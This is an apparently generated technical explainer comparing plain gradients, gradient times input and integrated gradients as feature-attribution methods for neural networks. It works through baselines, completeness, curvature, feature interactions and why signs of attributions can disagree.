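# Integrated gradients versus plain gradients: how reliably each gives the sign and size of a feature's effect in a neural network

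## What do the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients compute?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training tunes until the outputs fit a body of data. Nobody can tell by looking at millions of these values why a particular input produced its output. Feature attribution is one way to explain a prediction. An attribution method takes the trained network and one prediction, and gives each part of the input a signed number. The number is positive if that part raised the output and negative if it lowered it, and its absolute value is larger when the effect was larger.

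The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) are three closely related methods that use derivatives to estimate the sign and size of a feature's effect. They are easy to compute, and researchers have applied them to networks that label photographs, predict the next word or grade retinal scans. The methods often disagree, sometimes about whether a feature raised or lowered the output. This is partly because they measure different things, so we need to define them before judging which to believe.

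### Slopes and contributions

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, treats the trained network as a function f that takes a list of real numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a single real number f(x). The entries xᵢ are the features. In a medical network, they might be clinical variables, and f(x) the evidence for some condition. A classifier with many classes has many outputs, so the analyst picks one to explain, usually the score of a particular class. An attribution assigns one real number to each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) writes it as a vector φ(f, x) with d entries. The features don't have to be the raw inputs. An analyst can also compute an attribution for a neuron halfway through the network by treating its activation as a feature and the remaining layers as f.

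The gradient for feature i is the partial derivative ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and every other feature stays fixed. Its units are output per unit of feature. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the gradient is the coefficient wᵢ at every input. Practitioners have long used the coefficients of linear models to understand what those models do, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes gradients as the natural analogue of those coefficients for deep networks. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all features in one backward pass.

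Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's own value, giving xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The products are $105,000 and $10,000, so nearly all of the predicted $115,000 comes from the first. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders, but both are correct, because the gradients help decide what to change and the products show where the present total comes from. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same distinction between how sensitive an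 output is to an input and how much the input contributes to the output.

In a nonlinear network, gradient times input only estimates a feature's contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains it as a first-order Taylor approximation, which follows the tangent to f at x back to the point where the input is zero and measures the change along it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that this implicitly uses zero as a reference point. A feature whose value is zero therefore gets an attribution of zero, however much the network depends on it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly finds a black ball on a white background. If the image format codes black as 0, gradient times input will never highlight the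 ball.

The remedy is to make the reference point explicit by choosing a baseline, x′, a second input with a value for every feature, against which the analyst measures contributions. The baseline is usually meant to represent the absence of information. Common choices listed by Sarpong and Commey are all zeros, the mean of the data, a draw from the training set, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice matters because a baseline value can have a meaning of its own. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of blood sugar, where zero would mean a dying patient, not a missing measurement. The difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the feature's displacement. With a baseline other than zero, gradient times input becomes gradient times displacement.

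### Saturation, and the idea of averaging along a path

Both of these quantities use the slope at one point only, the input itself, and that point can be unrepresentative. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one feature and one unit:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of modern networks. Here the output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have raised it. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0.

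Integrated gradients replace the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, so all features change together, each in proportion to its own displacement. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along this line, and multiplying by the feature's displacement converts that average slope into a contribution. In the example, the point is at 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. The displacement is 2, so IG is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the function's full rise from baseline to input.

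For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so software computes a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With m = 5, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the estimate is 0.8. With m = 25, it is 0.96. With m = 1, the only point in the sum is the input itself and the formula becomes gradient times displacement, which is why *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes input times gradient as single-step integrated gradients. The same paper notes that researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered gradient times input and named it attribution patching. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

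In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like the toy function. They took a 22-layer image classifier and thirty random photographs, and scaled the brightness of each photograph from black up to its normal level. The score of the predicted class flattened out for all thirty, and for most of them it did so by a fifth of full brightness. The scores also flattened before the classifier's last step, which converts them into probabilities between 0 and 1, so that step alone does not explain the flattening. In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas left the label unchanged and raised the score slightly to 0.997, so the prediction did not need the pixels there, despite their large gradients.

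The paper then compared gradients with IG on larger samples. When the researchers blacked out the 5,000 pixels that each method ranked highest, the score fell further on average under IG's ranking across 150 images. IG also placed a larger share of the attribution inside a box that people had drawn around the object on 82 of 100 images. The researchers warned that a blacked-out image looks like nothing in the training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. Both tests concern which pixels matter most, and neither tests whether a pixel with a positive number raised the score. The two methods did give opposite signs in one example, where a language model predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more". The word "more" received +0.6609 from IG and −0.0009 from the gradient.

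The 2017 paper instead argued for IG from axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom, as the saturation example shows. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in their two papers, avoids the problem by propagating finite differences from a reference input through the layers instead of derivatives. But it can assign different attributions to two networks that compute the same function in different ways, which Sundararajan and colleagues considered another defect. IG depends only on the gradients of f, so it gives both networks the same attributions. Economists had used the same integral, called Aumann–Shapley, since the 1970s to divide the cost of a project among the parties who share it.

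### Completeness

IG has a property that neither the gradient nor gradient times input has in general. The attributions add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

IG₁(x) + … + IG_d(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline and for any network that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, including the usual ReLU networks. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of displacement times gradient. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both the total change in output and the sum of the IG attributions, so the two are equal.

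A linear model with two features makes it easy to check by hand. Let f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 5, with input (4, 1) and baseline (1, 2). The displacements are 3 and −1. The gradients are 2 and −3 at every point of the path, so averaging changes nothing and IG is simply the coefficient times the displacement: 2 × 3 = 6 for the first feature and −3 × −1 = 3 for the second. They sum to 9. The output is 10 at the input and 1 at the baseline, a difference of 9. (The second feature has a negative coefficient and a positive attribution, because its value lies below the baseline.)

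Completeness also provides a way to check whether the sum approximating the integral has enough steps. If the attributions from a five-step sum add up to 0.8 while the output changed by 1, the sum needs more steps. However, completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the features. The 2017 paper notes that one could integrate along many curved paths from baseline to input, and each would give its own complete set of attributions.

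### Two further quantities for comparison

A gradient and an IG attribution are in different units, so it makes little sense to compare their sizes directly. Dividing IG by the displacement gives the path-averaged slope, which is the integral in the IG formula without the displacement factor. Like the gradient, it is in units of output per unit of feature. DeepLIFT has a close counterpart, a contribution divided by a difference from reference, which Shrikumar and colleagues liken to a partial derivative over a finite step. In finance, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the same idea to explain why a bank's forecast moved between two runs. It takes the earlier run as the baseline and describes each input's share as its average sensitivity along the path times the change in that input. When a feature is at its baseline value, IG is zero and the division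 is undefined, although the average slope still exists.

The removal effect is the change in the network's output when one feature is set to its baseline value and the others are left alone: f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ). Computing it requires no derivatives. Ancona and colleagues, who call it Occlusion-1 and use a baseline of zero, show that it too is a displacement times an average slope, taken along a line on which only feature i moves and the rest keep their input values. Gradient times displacement, IG and the removal effect therefore multiply the same displacement by a slope and differ only in where the slope is taken. Gradient times displacement uses the slope at the input, IG uses the average along the diagonal from the baseline, and the removal effect uses the average along one axis. All three agree in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere, and Ancona and colleagues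 prove that they agree in full only when the model behaves linearly.

IG and the removal effect differ when features can substitute for each other. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that computes f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Either input alone is enough to bring the output to 1, so each input's removal effect is 0, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. IG attributes ½ to each input. The table compares this case with the two earlier examples.

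| Quantity | Formula | Saturated feature, x = 2 | Second feature of the linear model | Either of two redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Gradient times displacement | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × gradient | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient on the path | 1 | 3 | ½ |
| Path-averaged slope | IG ÷ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) | ½ | −3 | ½ |
| Removal effect | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at baseline) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

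Much of the experimental evidence also involves two other methods, one of which is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it. SHAP starts with no feature values known, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes with each addition. It then averages each feature's change over all possible orders. This is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the feature's effect over every subset of the other features. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, just as IG does with the mean as baseline.

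SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it after finding that the gradient for a single pixel could vary widely between images that look identical to people. The result is still a slope, averaged over a small neighbourhood of the input, and it involves no baseline or displacement.

### Why a ranking is not enough

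Many uses of attribution need only an importance ranking, which orders features by the absolute size of their attributions and ignores the signs. A heatmap that shows which part of a photograph mattered is one example. Other uses need more than a ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit features, where the score is an amount of money and an explanation should account for all of it. Samek and colleagues mention people who receive a poor prediction and want to know what they could change to improve it.

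Suppose a network that scores loan applications turns someone down, and income ranks as the most important feature. The applicant learns that income mattered, but not whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval. For that, they need the sign of income's effect. To choose between earning $5,000 more a year and paying off $5,000 of debt, they also need the sizes of both effects, in comparable units. Someone auditing the lender needs the same information, because a network that marks applicants down for earning more has probably learned something wrong. A ranking error might lead the applicant to choose the second-best remedy, but a sign error, where the attribution has the opposite sign to the effect it is used to estimate, would lead them to change a feature in the wrong direction.

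## Why can the methods give the same feature opposite signs?

Suppose the rejected loan applicant earns $30,000 a year, the average applicant earns $50,000, and the network's score rises steadily with income. The gradient for income is positive because earning more would raise the score. IG with the average applicant as its baseline gives income a negative attribution because earning less than average has lowered the score. Both numbers are correct, and the applicant can use the gradient to see what to change and the IG attribution to see why the bank turned them down.

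The signs can differ because the feature is below its baseline, as in this example, because the network's response to the feature is nonlinear, or because that response depends on other features. People call four different quantities "the effect" of a feature, so we need to separate them before going through these causes.

### Four meanings of "effect"

The *local slope* is simply the gradient at the input being explained.

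The *effect of a chosen finite change* is the difference between two runs of the network, one with the feature as it is and one with the feature moved by a stated amount, such as $5,000 of income. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call it a forward marginal effect. They recommend it over the derivative because people read a derivative as the effect of a one-unit change, and on a curved function the two can differ greatly. In one of their illustrations, the tangent's error is almost as large as the whole change in the prediction. A forward difference is exact for its step, but the analyst has to choose that step, and a large one can move the input outside the range of the training data. The removal effect is also the effect of a finite change, with the distance to the baseline as its step and the change measured from baseline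 to input.

A *contribution relative to a baseline* is a feature's share of the difference f(x) − f(x′). IG and SHAP both compute such shares, and gradient times displacement estimates them. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) notes that this contribution has one standard definition for linear models. That definition can be extended to nonlinear models in several ways, which can disagree with each other and with the gradient.

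Finally, the *average effect over a population* is the mean of the slope, or of a finite change, across many inputs. No attribution for a single prediction estimates this. Even a correctly computed average can mislead, because individual effects with opposite signs may cancel and make the feature appear to have no effect, as Scholbeck and colleagues warn. Averaging signed IG attributions over the data is worse, because in a linear model with the data mean as the baseline, the displacements average to zero and so do the attributions, however large the coefficient is.

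Much of the literature uses a coarser division. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, and argue that they serve different tasks. Someone who wants to alter a photograph imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels it needs slopes, whereas someone explaining the original label usually needs contributions. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) likewise recommends comparing methods only within the same group. A simulated regression in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates the difference. Three of the features had linear effects, and the gradient for each was close to 1 whatever the feature's value. These gradients estimated the slopes well but did not show how much each feature added to a particular prediction.

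Some methods are worth ruling out before any comparison because the sign of their output has no meaning for the individual feature. Saliency maps, for example, often show the absolute value of the gradient. A less obvious case is a recent variant of IG presented in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), which splits each small change in output along the path among the features using nonnegative weights. For f = 3x₁ − x₂, the output rises steadily from 0 to 2 along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). IG attributes 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, but splitting the rise with nonnegative weights cannot give x₂ a negative share. Myana and colleagues designed the method to produce stable maps of where an image classifier's evidence lies, and losing the sign may not matter for that purpose.

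### Negative displacement

The two methods can give opposite signs even for a linear function. Let f(x) = 3x, with input x = −0.5 and baseline 0. The gradient is 3. IG multiplies this by the input's displacement from the baseline, −0.5, to give −1.5, which equals the change in output, f(−0.5) − f(0). The gradient is positive because raising x would raise the output, while IG is negative because the current value of x gives a lower output than the baseline does.

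Dividing IG by the displacement removes the disagreement, because it gives the path-averaged slope, −1.5 ÷ −0.5 = 3. The sign of an IG attribution is always the sign of the displacement times the sign of this slope. Comparing the sign of IG with the sign of the gradient is therefore partly a comparison of the feature's value with its baseline, which has nothing to do with the network. But dividing also removes the information about whether the rejected applicant's income counted for or against them, so an analyst should divide only when the question is about slopes.

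*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* provides evidence that such disagreements can arise even when neither the methods nor the network is at fault. The researchers trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables and known equations. They also computed slopes directly from the equations, without using the network, and multiplied these slopes by the variables' values. The slopes correlated well with the network's gradients, and the products correlated well with its gradient times input. But the signed values of the slopes and gradients were almost uncorrelated with those of the products and gradient times input, with coefficients from −0.08 to 0.02. For absolute values, the correlation reached 0.35. Two of the three variables switch between positive and negative values as the system evolves, so multiplying a slope by the variable's value will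 often reverse its sign.

The displacement also depends on choices that the analyst might not notice making. Suppose someone recodes the feature in the example as u = x + 1. The function becomes f = 3u − 3 and the input becomes u = 0.5. The gradient is still 3, but gradient times input changes from −1.5 to 1.5. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the same effect in image classifiers: adding a constant to the inputs left the gradient's heatmap unchanged but altered that of gradient times input. IG changes in the same way if the analyst keeps zero as the baseline in the new units. If the baseline moves with the data, to u = 1, IG is still (0.5 − 1) × 3 = −1.5.

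Even a carefully chosen baseline can reverse the sign, because changing the baseline changes what the input is compared with. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes an experiment in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on maps of yearly temperature and explained its output for 2022. With the 1850–1880 average as baseline, the attributions divided the warming since then among regions, highlighting land areas and mid-latitude oceans. With the slightly warmer year 2025 as baseline, they divided a deficit of 0.3°C. A region that was warmer in 2022 than in 1850–1880 but cooler than in 2025 has a positive displacement from the first baseline and a negative one from the second.

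Dividing by the displacement is awkward when the displacement is close to zero. If the baseline is a sample mean, a feature just above it might fall just below it in another sample, and IG would change sign although the slope had barely changed. These attributions are small, so the reversal has little effect on an account of the total, but a count of positive and negative attributions would treat them the same as large ones. When the displacement is exactly zero, the analyst can take the average gradient directly, before the software multiplies it by the displacement. Dividing a removal effect by a tiny displacement is riskier, because the removal effect is the difference between two nearly equal outputs and the division magnifies any rounding error.

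If a network has only one feature and it is close to its baseline, its path-averaged slope is close to its gradient. With several features, the path-averaged slope can be far from the gradient even for a feature close to its baseline, because the other features still move the whole way from their baselines and can change this feature's slope as they go.

### Curvature

A slope can also change sign between the baseline and the input. Take

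f(x) = 3x − 2x²

with input x = 1 and baseline 0. The output starts at 0, peaks at 1.125 when x = 0.75, and has fallen back to 1 at the input. The gradient is 3 − 4x, which at x = 1 is −1. IG is 1, because by completeness a single feature receives the whole change in output, and the removal effect is 1 for the same reason. The displacement is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. The path-averaged slope is +1 and the local slope is −1.

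If this function described a patient's response to a drug, the present dose would be better than none, but slightly more would be worse. The IG attribution or the removal effect would help a doctor decide whether to prescribe the drug, and the gradient would help in adjusting the dose. The gradient alone would not show how far to adjust it. Lowering x by 0.25 raises the output by 0.125, lowering it by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, and lowering it by 1 reduces the output by 1. Because the sign of the change can depend on the size of the step, the gradient predicts it reliably only for small steps.

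The gap between IG and gradient times displacement has an exact formula. Ramsauer (2026), in *What Input×Gradient Misses*, derives it by integration by parts, for functions with continuous second derivatives. Write s = x − x′ for the list of displacements, and gᵢ(α) for the gradient of feature i at the point x′ + αs on the path. Then IG for feature i is sᵢ times the integral of gᵢ(α) from 0 to 1. Integrating by parts gives

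∫₀¹ gᵢ(α) dα = [α gᵢ(α)]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ α gᵢ′(α) dα

The bracket equals gᵢ(1), the gradient at the input, because α is 0 at the other end. As for gᵢ′(α), the gradient of feature i changes along the path because every feature j is moving at the rate sⱼ. By the chain rule,

gᵢ′(α) = Σⱼ sⱼ × ∂²f(x′ + αs)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Putting these together and multiplying by sᵢ gives the identity:

IGᵢ(x) = sᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ sⱼ ∫₀¹ α × ∂²f(x′ + αs)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα

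IG equals gradient times displacement minus a term built from second derivatives along the path. In the example, s = 1 and the second derivative is −4 everywhere, so this term is the integral of α × (−4) from 0 to 1, which is −2. Gradient times displacement is −1, so IG is −1 − (−2) = 1.

The factor α gives bends near the input more weight than bends near the baseline. If the slope changes abruptly at one point on the path, the gradient at the input matches the slope after that point but not before it. Using this gradient to estimate the average therefore gives the wrong slope for nine-tenths of the path if the change comes at α = 0.9, but for only one-tenth if it comes at α = 0.1.

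Curvature often changes the size of an attribution without changing its sign. In Ramsauer's example, f(x) = x² with a zero baseline, gradient times input is 2x² and IG is x², so the two differ in size but never have opposite signs. For the signs to differ, the subtracted term must have the same sign as gradient times displacement and be larger in magnitude. This cannot happen if the feature's gradient keeps one sign along the path, since an average of positive slopes is positive. The gradients that IG software already computes at points along the path therefore show whether a reversal is possible, as long as the points are close enough together to catch every change of sign.

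The identity needs a different reading for ReLU networks. These are piecewise linear: they divide the input space into regions, and within each region the function is flat or a straight slope. The second derivatives are zero in every region and undefined on the boundaries. Someone who inserted those zeros into the identity would conclude that IG always equals gradient times displacement, which the saturated network already disproves. The curvature is in the kinks between regions, where the gradient jumps. Suppose the path crosses kinks at α₁, α₂ and so on, and the gradient of feature i jumps by Jₖ at kink k. The integral becomes a sum:

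IGᵢ(x) = sᵢ × (∂f(x)/∂xᵢ − Σₖ αₖ × Jₖ)

A ReLU function with the same numbers as the quadratic shows how this works:

f(x) = 3x − 4 max(0, x − 0.5)

The slope is 3 up to x = 0.5 and −1 after it, so the output rises to 1.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, the path crosses one kink, at α = 0.5, where the gradient changes by −4. IG is therefore −1 − (0.5 × −4) = 1, which again has the opposite sign to the gradient at x = 1.

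Sampling second derivatives near the input cannot detect such kinks. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that in a ReLU network the average of any number of samples is still zero. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) avoids this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation that turns each kink into a short bend. Increasing its parameter β makes the bend narrower and sharper but doesn't alter the total change in slope across it. *SmoothHess* instead averages the whole network's output over nearby inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The paper tested both methods on a small network that had memorised a surface whose mixed second derivative differed in each quadrant around the origin (5, 3, 12 and −10, which average 2.5). *SmoothHess* gave about 2.5 at all but the smallest amounts of smoothing, while SoftPlus did so only within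 a narrow range of β. The curvature estimated for a ReLU network therefore depends on how one smooths the network. To find only the size of the subtracted term, one can compute gradient times displacement and IG and take the difference, which requires no second derivatives.

### Interaction

The sum in the identity runs over all features. The term with j = i is the feature's own curvature, and the terms with j ≠ i are interactions, in which one feature changes the slope of another. An interaction can reverse a sign even when the response to each feature, with the others held fixed, is a straight line. Consider

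f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 1.5x₂)

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). When x₂ is 0, raising x₁ raises the output. When x₂ is 1, raising x₁ lowers it. The gradient for x₁ is 1 − 1.5x₂, which at the input is −0.5. The removal effect is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = −0.5 − 0 = −0.5. But along IG's path x₂ grows together with x₁, so the slope for x₁ is 1 − 1.5α, which is positive for the first two-thirds of the way. It averages 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and since the displacement is 1, IG is +0.25.

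The identity gives the same IG for x₁. The mixed second derivative is −1.5, so the integral of α × (−1.5) is −0.75, and −0.5 − (−0.75) = 0.25. Completeness also holds, since IG for x₂ is −0.75 and the two attributions add up to −0.5, the change in output from baseline to input. The removal effects, −0.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, add up to −2, four times that change.

IG's positive number for x₁ is the average of the feature's effects with and without x₂. If x₂ is absent, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. If x₂ is present, as it is in the input being explained, the same change lowers the output by 0.5. The average is 0.25. Baseline Shapley, a form of SHAP, also averages each feature's effect over the possible contexts, replacing absent features with their baseline values. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022)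 proves that the two methods agree exactly on any model made of additive terms and simple products of different features.

With other kinds of interaction, IG differs from the average of "absent" and "present" because its path also passes through states in which x₂ is partly present. Change the function to x₁(1 − 2.5x₂²), with the same input and baseline. The effect of x₁ is 1 without x₂ and −1.5 with it, so baseline Shapley gives x₁ the average, −0.25. IG gives 1 − 2.5/3, or about +0.17, because halfway along the path x₂² is only a quarter. The two methods give x₁ opposite signs even though they divide the same total and use the same baseline. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, with a zero baseline, IG splits a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents. So x₁x₂² goes one-third to x₁ and two-thirds to x₂, while the Shapley value gives each feature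 half. The paper describes IG's division as more sophisticated because it accounts for the form of the interaction. Feng and colleagues found fairly modest differences between the methods when they fitted ReLU networks to simulated data, and they recommend choosing by convenience.

A reader cannot tell from an IG attribution of 0.25 that it is the average of two effects with opposite signs. Butler and colleagues make the same point about a model of bicycle rentals, where the response to wind may depend on the temperature but the attributions for wind and temperature will not show it. They propose applying IG twice, which splits each attribution into a part for the feature itself and a part for each pair. In our example, the 0.25 for x₁ splits into 0.625 for x₁ alone and −0.375 for the pair. The −0.75 for x₂ splits into −0.375 for x₂ alone and −0.375 for the pair. The negative value for the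 pair means that the two features work against each other. However, the split does not isolate the interaction completely, because each feature's own part still includes some of the product's effect. The function has no term in x₂ alone, so all of x₂'s own part comes from the product. The product also reduces x₁'s own part to 0.625 from 1, the effect x₁ has when x₂ is absent.

Whether it is reasonable to count contexts in which x₂ is absent, even though it is present in the input, depends on what the analyst wants to explain. If the analyst is considering removing x₁ from this particular input, those contexts are irrelevant and an attribution of +0.25 would be misleading. But ignoring them also causes problems when the goal is to divide the whole change from the baseline among the features, because removal effects can count the same change several times or, when features are redundant, not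 at all.

Ancona and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, IG highlighted the empty middle of the digit, but removal effects did not. When the researchers removed pixels one at a time, going in order of removal effect changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, going in order of IG had changed it more. They interpret this to mean that one blank pixel in the middle hardly matters by itself, but many together are good evidence for a zero.

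The path determines IG's mixture of contexts regardless of the data, so the mixture is not a population average either. Suppose x₂ is 1 for nine people in ten and 0 for the rest. The average slope for x₁ is then 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35. If x₂ is instead 1 for two-thirds of people, the average slope is zero, even though x₁ has a substantial effect on everyone. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG for the input (1, 1) is +0.25 in both populations.

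### Which sign is correct?

The table collects the examples, all with a baseline of zero, and shows which method gives which quantity.

| Quantity | f = 3x at x = −0.5 | f = 3x − 2x² at x = 1 | x₁ in f = x₁(1 − 1.5x₂) at (1, 1) | Method that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | Gradient |
| Change in output if the feature rises by 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.25 | Two runs of the network |
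| Change in output from baseline to present value, other features as they are | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Removal effect |
| Share of the total change, all features moving together | −1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | IG |
| That share per unit of displacement | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | Path-averaged slope |
| Average slope in a population whose features average 0.9 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.35 | Gradient averaged over the population |

The table has no row for gradient times displacement because it does not generally equal any of the quantities listed. Its values in the three examples are −1.5, −1 and −0.5. It matches both IG and the removal effect on the straight line, and neither on the curve. In the interaction, it matches the removal effect because the function is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, but it does not match IG.

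When the two methods give opposite signs, either one can be wrong, depending on which effect is meant. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two disagreeing attribution methods is correct, because choosing between them means choosing between axioms. That is right as long as nobody has specified the effect. Suppose the effect is how a feature's present value changes the output compared with zero. In the third example, setting x₁ back to zero would raise the output by 0.5, so its present value is lowering the output and IG's +0.25 has the wrong sign. In the second example, the present value of x has raised the output, so the gradient's −1 has the wrong sign.

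Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no method that assigns one number to each input feature can satisfy two reasonable requirements for all piecewise linear functions. The first is a weak form of completeness: the output must be recoverable from the attributions and the input. The second is that inputs in the same linear region must receive the same attributions, since the network responds to small changes in the same way throughout the region. Gradients meet only the second requirement and IG only the first. Such a method cannot guarantee both because a linear function of d features has d + 1 parameters, a coefficient for each feature and a constant, and d numbers that stay the same across the region cannot encode all of them.

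In the earlier ReLU example, 3x − 4 max(0, x − 0.5), the two methods can give opposite signs. For every x above 0.5, the function equals 2 − x, so the gradient is −1. IG with a baseline of 0 equals the output itself, so it is +1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 3. It changes sign at x = 2, although the slope does not change there. Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to also give attributions to the network's biases, the constants added inside its units. At x = 1, their method attributes −1 to the input, which is gradient times input, and +2 to the bias inside the ReLU. These add up to the output of 1, and the input's attribution keeps the sign of the local slope.

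## Why is a sign harder to get right than a ranking of importance?

Once an analyst has chosen which effect they mean, an attribution is an estimate of that effect, and an error in the estimate can reverse the sign without changing the ranking. If a feature's true effect is 0.1 and its attribution is −0.1, the sign is wrong, but the feature is still correctly ranked near the bottom of the list.

### A model of sign errors

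Suppose an attribution equals the true effect e plus a random error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The sign is wrong when the error has the opposite sign to e and is larger than e. This happens with probability

P(sign error) = Φ(−|e| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An effect half as large as σ gets the wrong sign 31% of the time, an effect equal to σ 16% of the time, and an effect of 2σ only 2% of the time.

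Suppose 100 features have independent errors, and ten have effects of 6σ while the other ninety have effects of 0.5σ. On average, about 28 of the ninety weak features get the wrong sign. Yet the ten strong features fill the top ten places, in some order, more than 95% of the time, so someone who only wanted to know which ten features matter most would rarely notice a problem.

The model assumes that the errors average to zero, which is not always true. In the earlier example x₁(1 − 1.5x₂), IG gives x₁ an attribution of +0.25, but its removal effect is −0.5. An analyst who uses IG to estimate the removal effect makes an error of 0.75 every time, and averaging will not correct it.

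Backpropagation computes the gradient of a given network exactly, apart from rounding. Error arises when an analyst uses that gradient to estimate something broader, such as the slope in the population that supplied the training data, the effect that a retrained network would show, or the effect of the feature over a range of values.

### A good fit does not fix the slope

Training adjusts a network until its outputs fit the data, and this constrains its slopes only indirectly. Suppose the true relation is y = x for x between 0 and 1, and the network has learned

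f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

Suppose the true function is y = x and a network learns f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01. The true slope is 1 everywhere, but the network's gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at about 47% of inputs. Integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of 0 gives the right sign for every x above 0.01, because by completeness the attribution equals f(x), which is positive there. With many features this guarantee is weaker, because completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions.

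Klyne and Shah (2023) warn in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* that models that predict well can have arbitrarily bad derivatives. Decision trees are an extreme case. Their predictions are constant within each region, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists.

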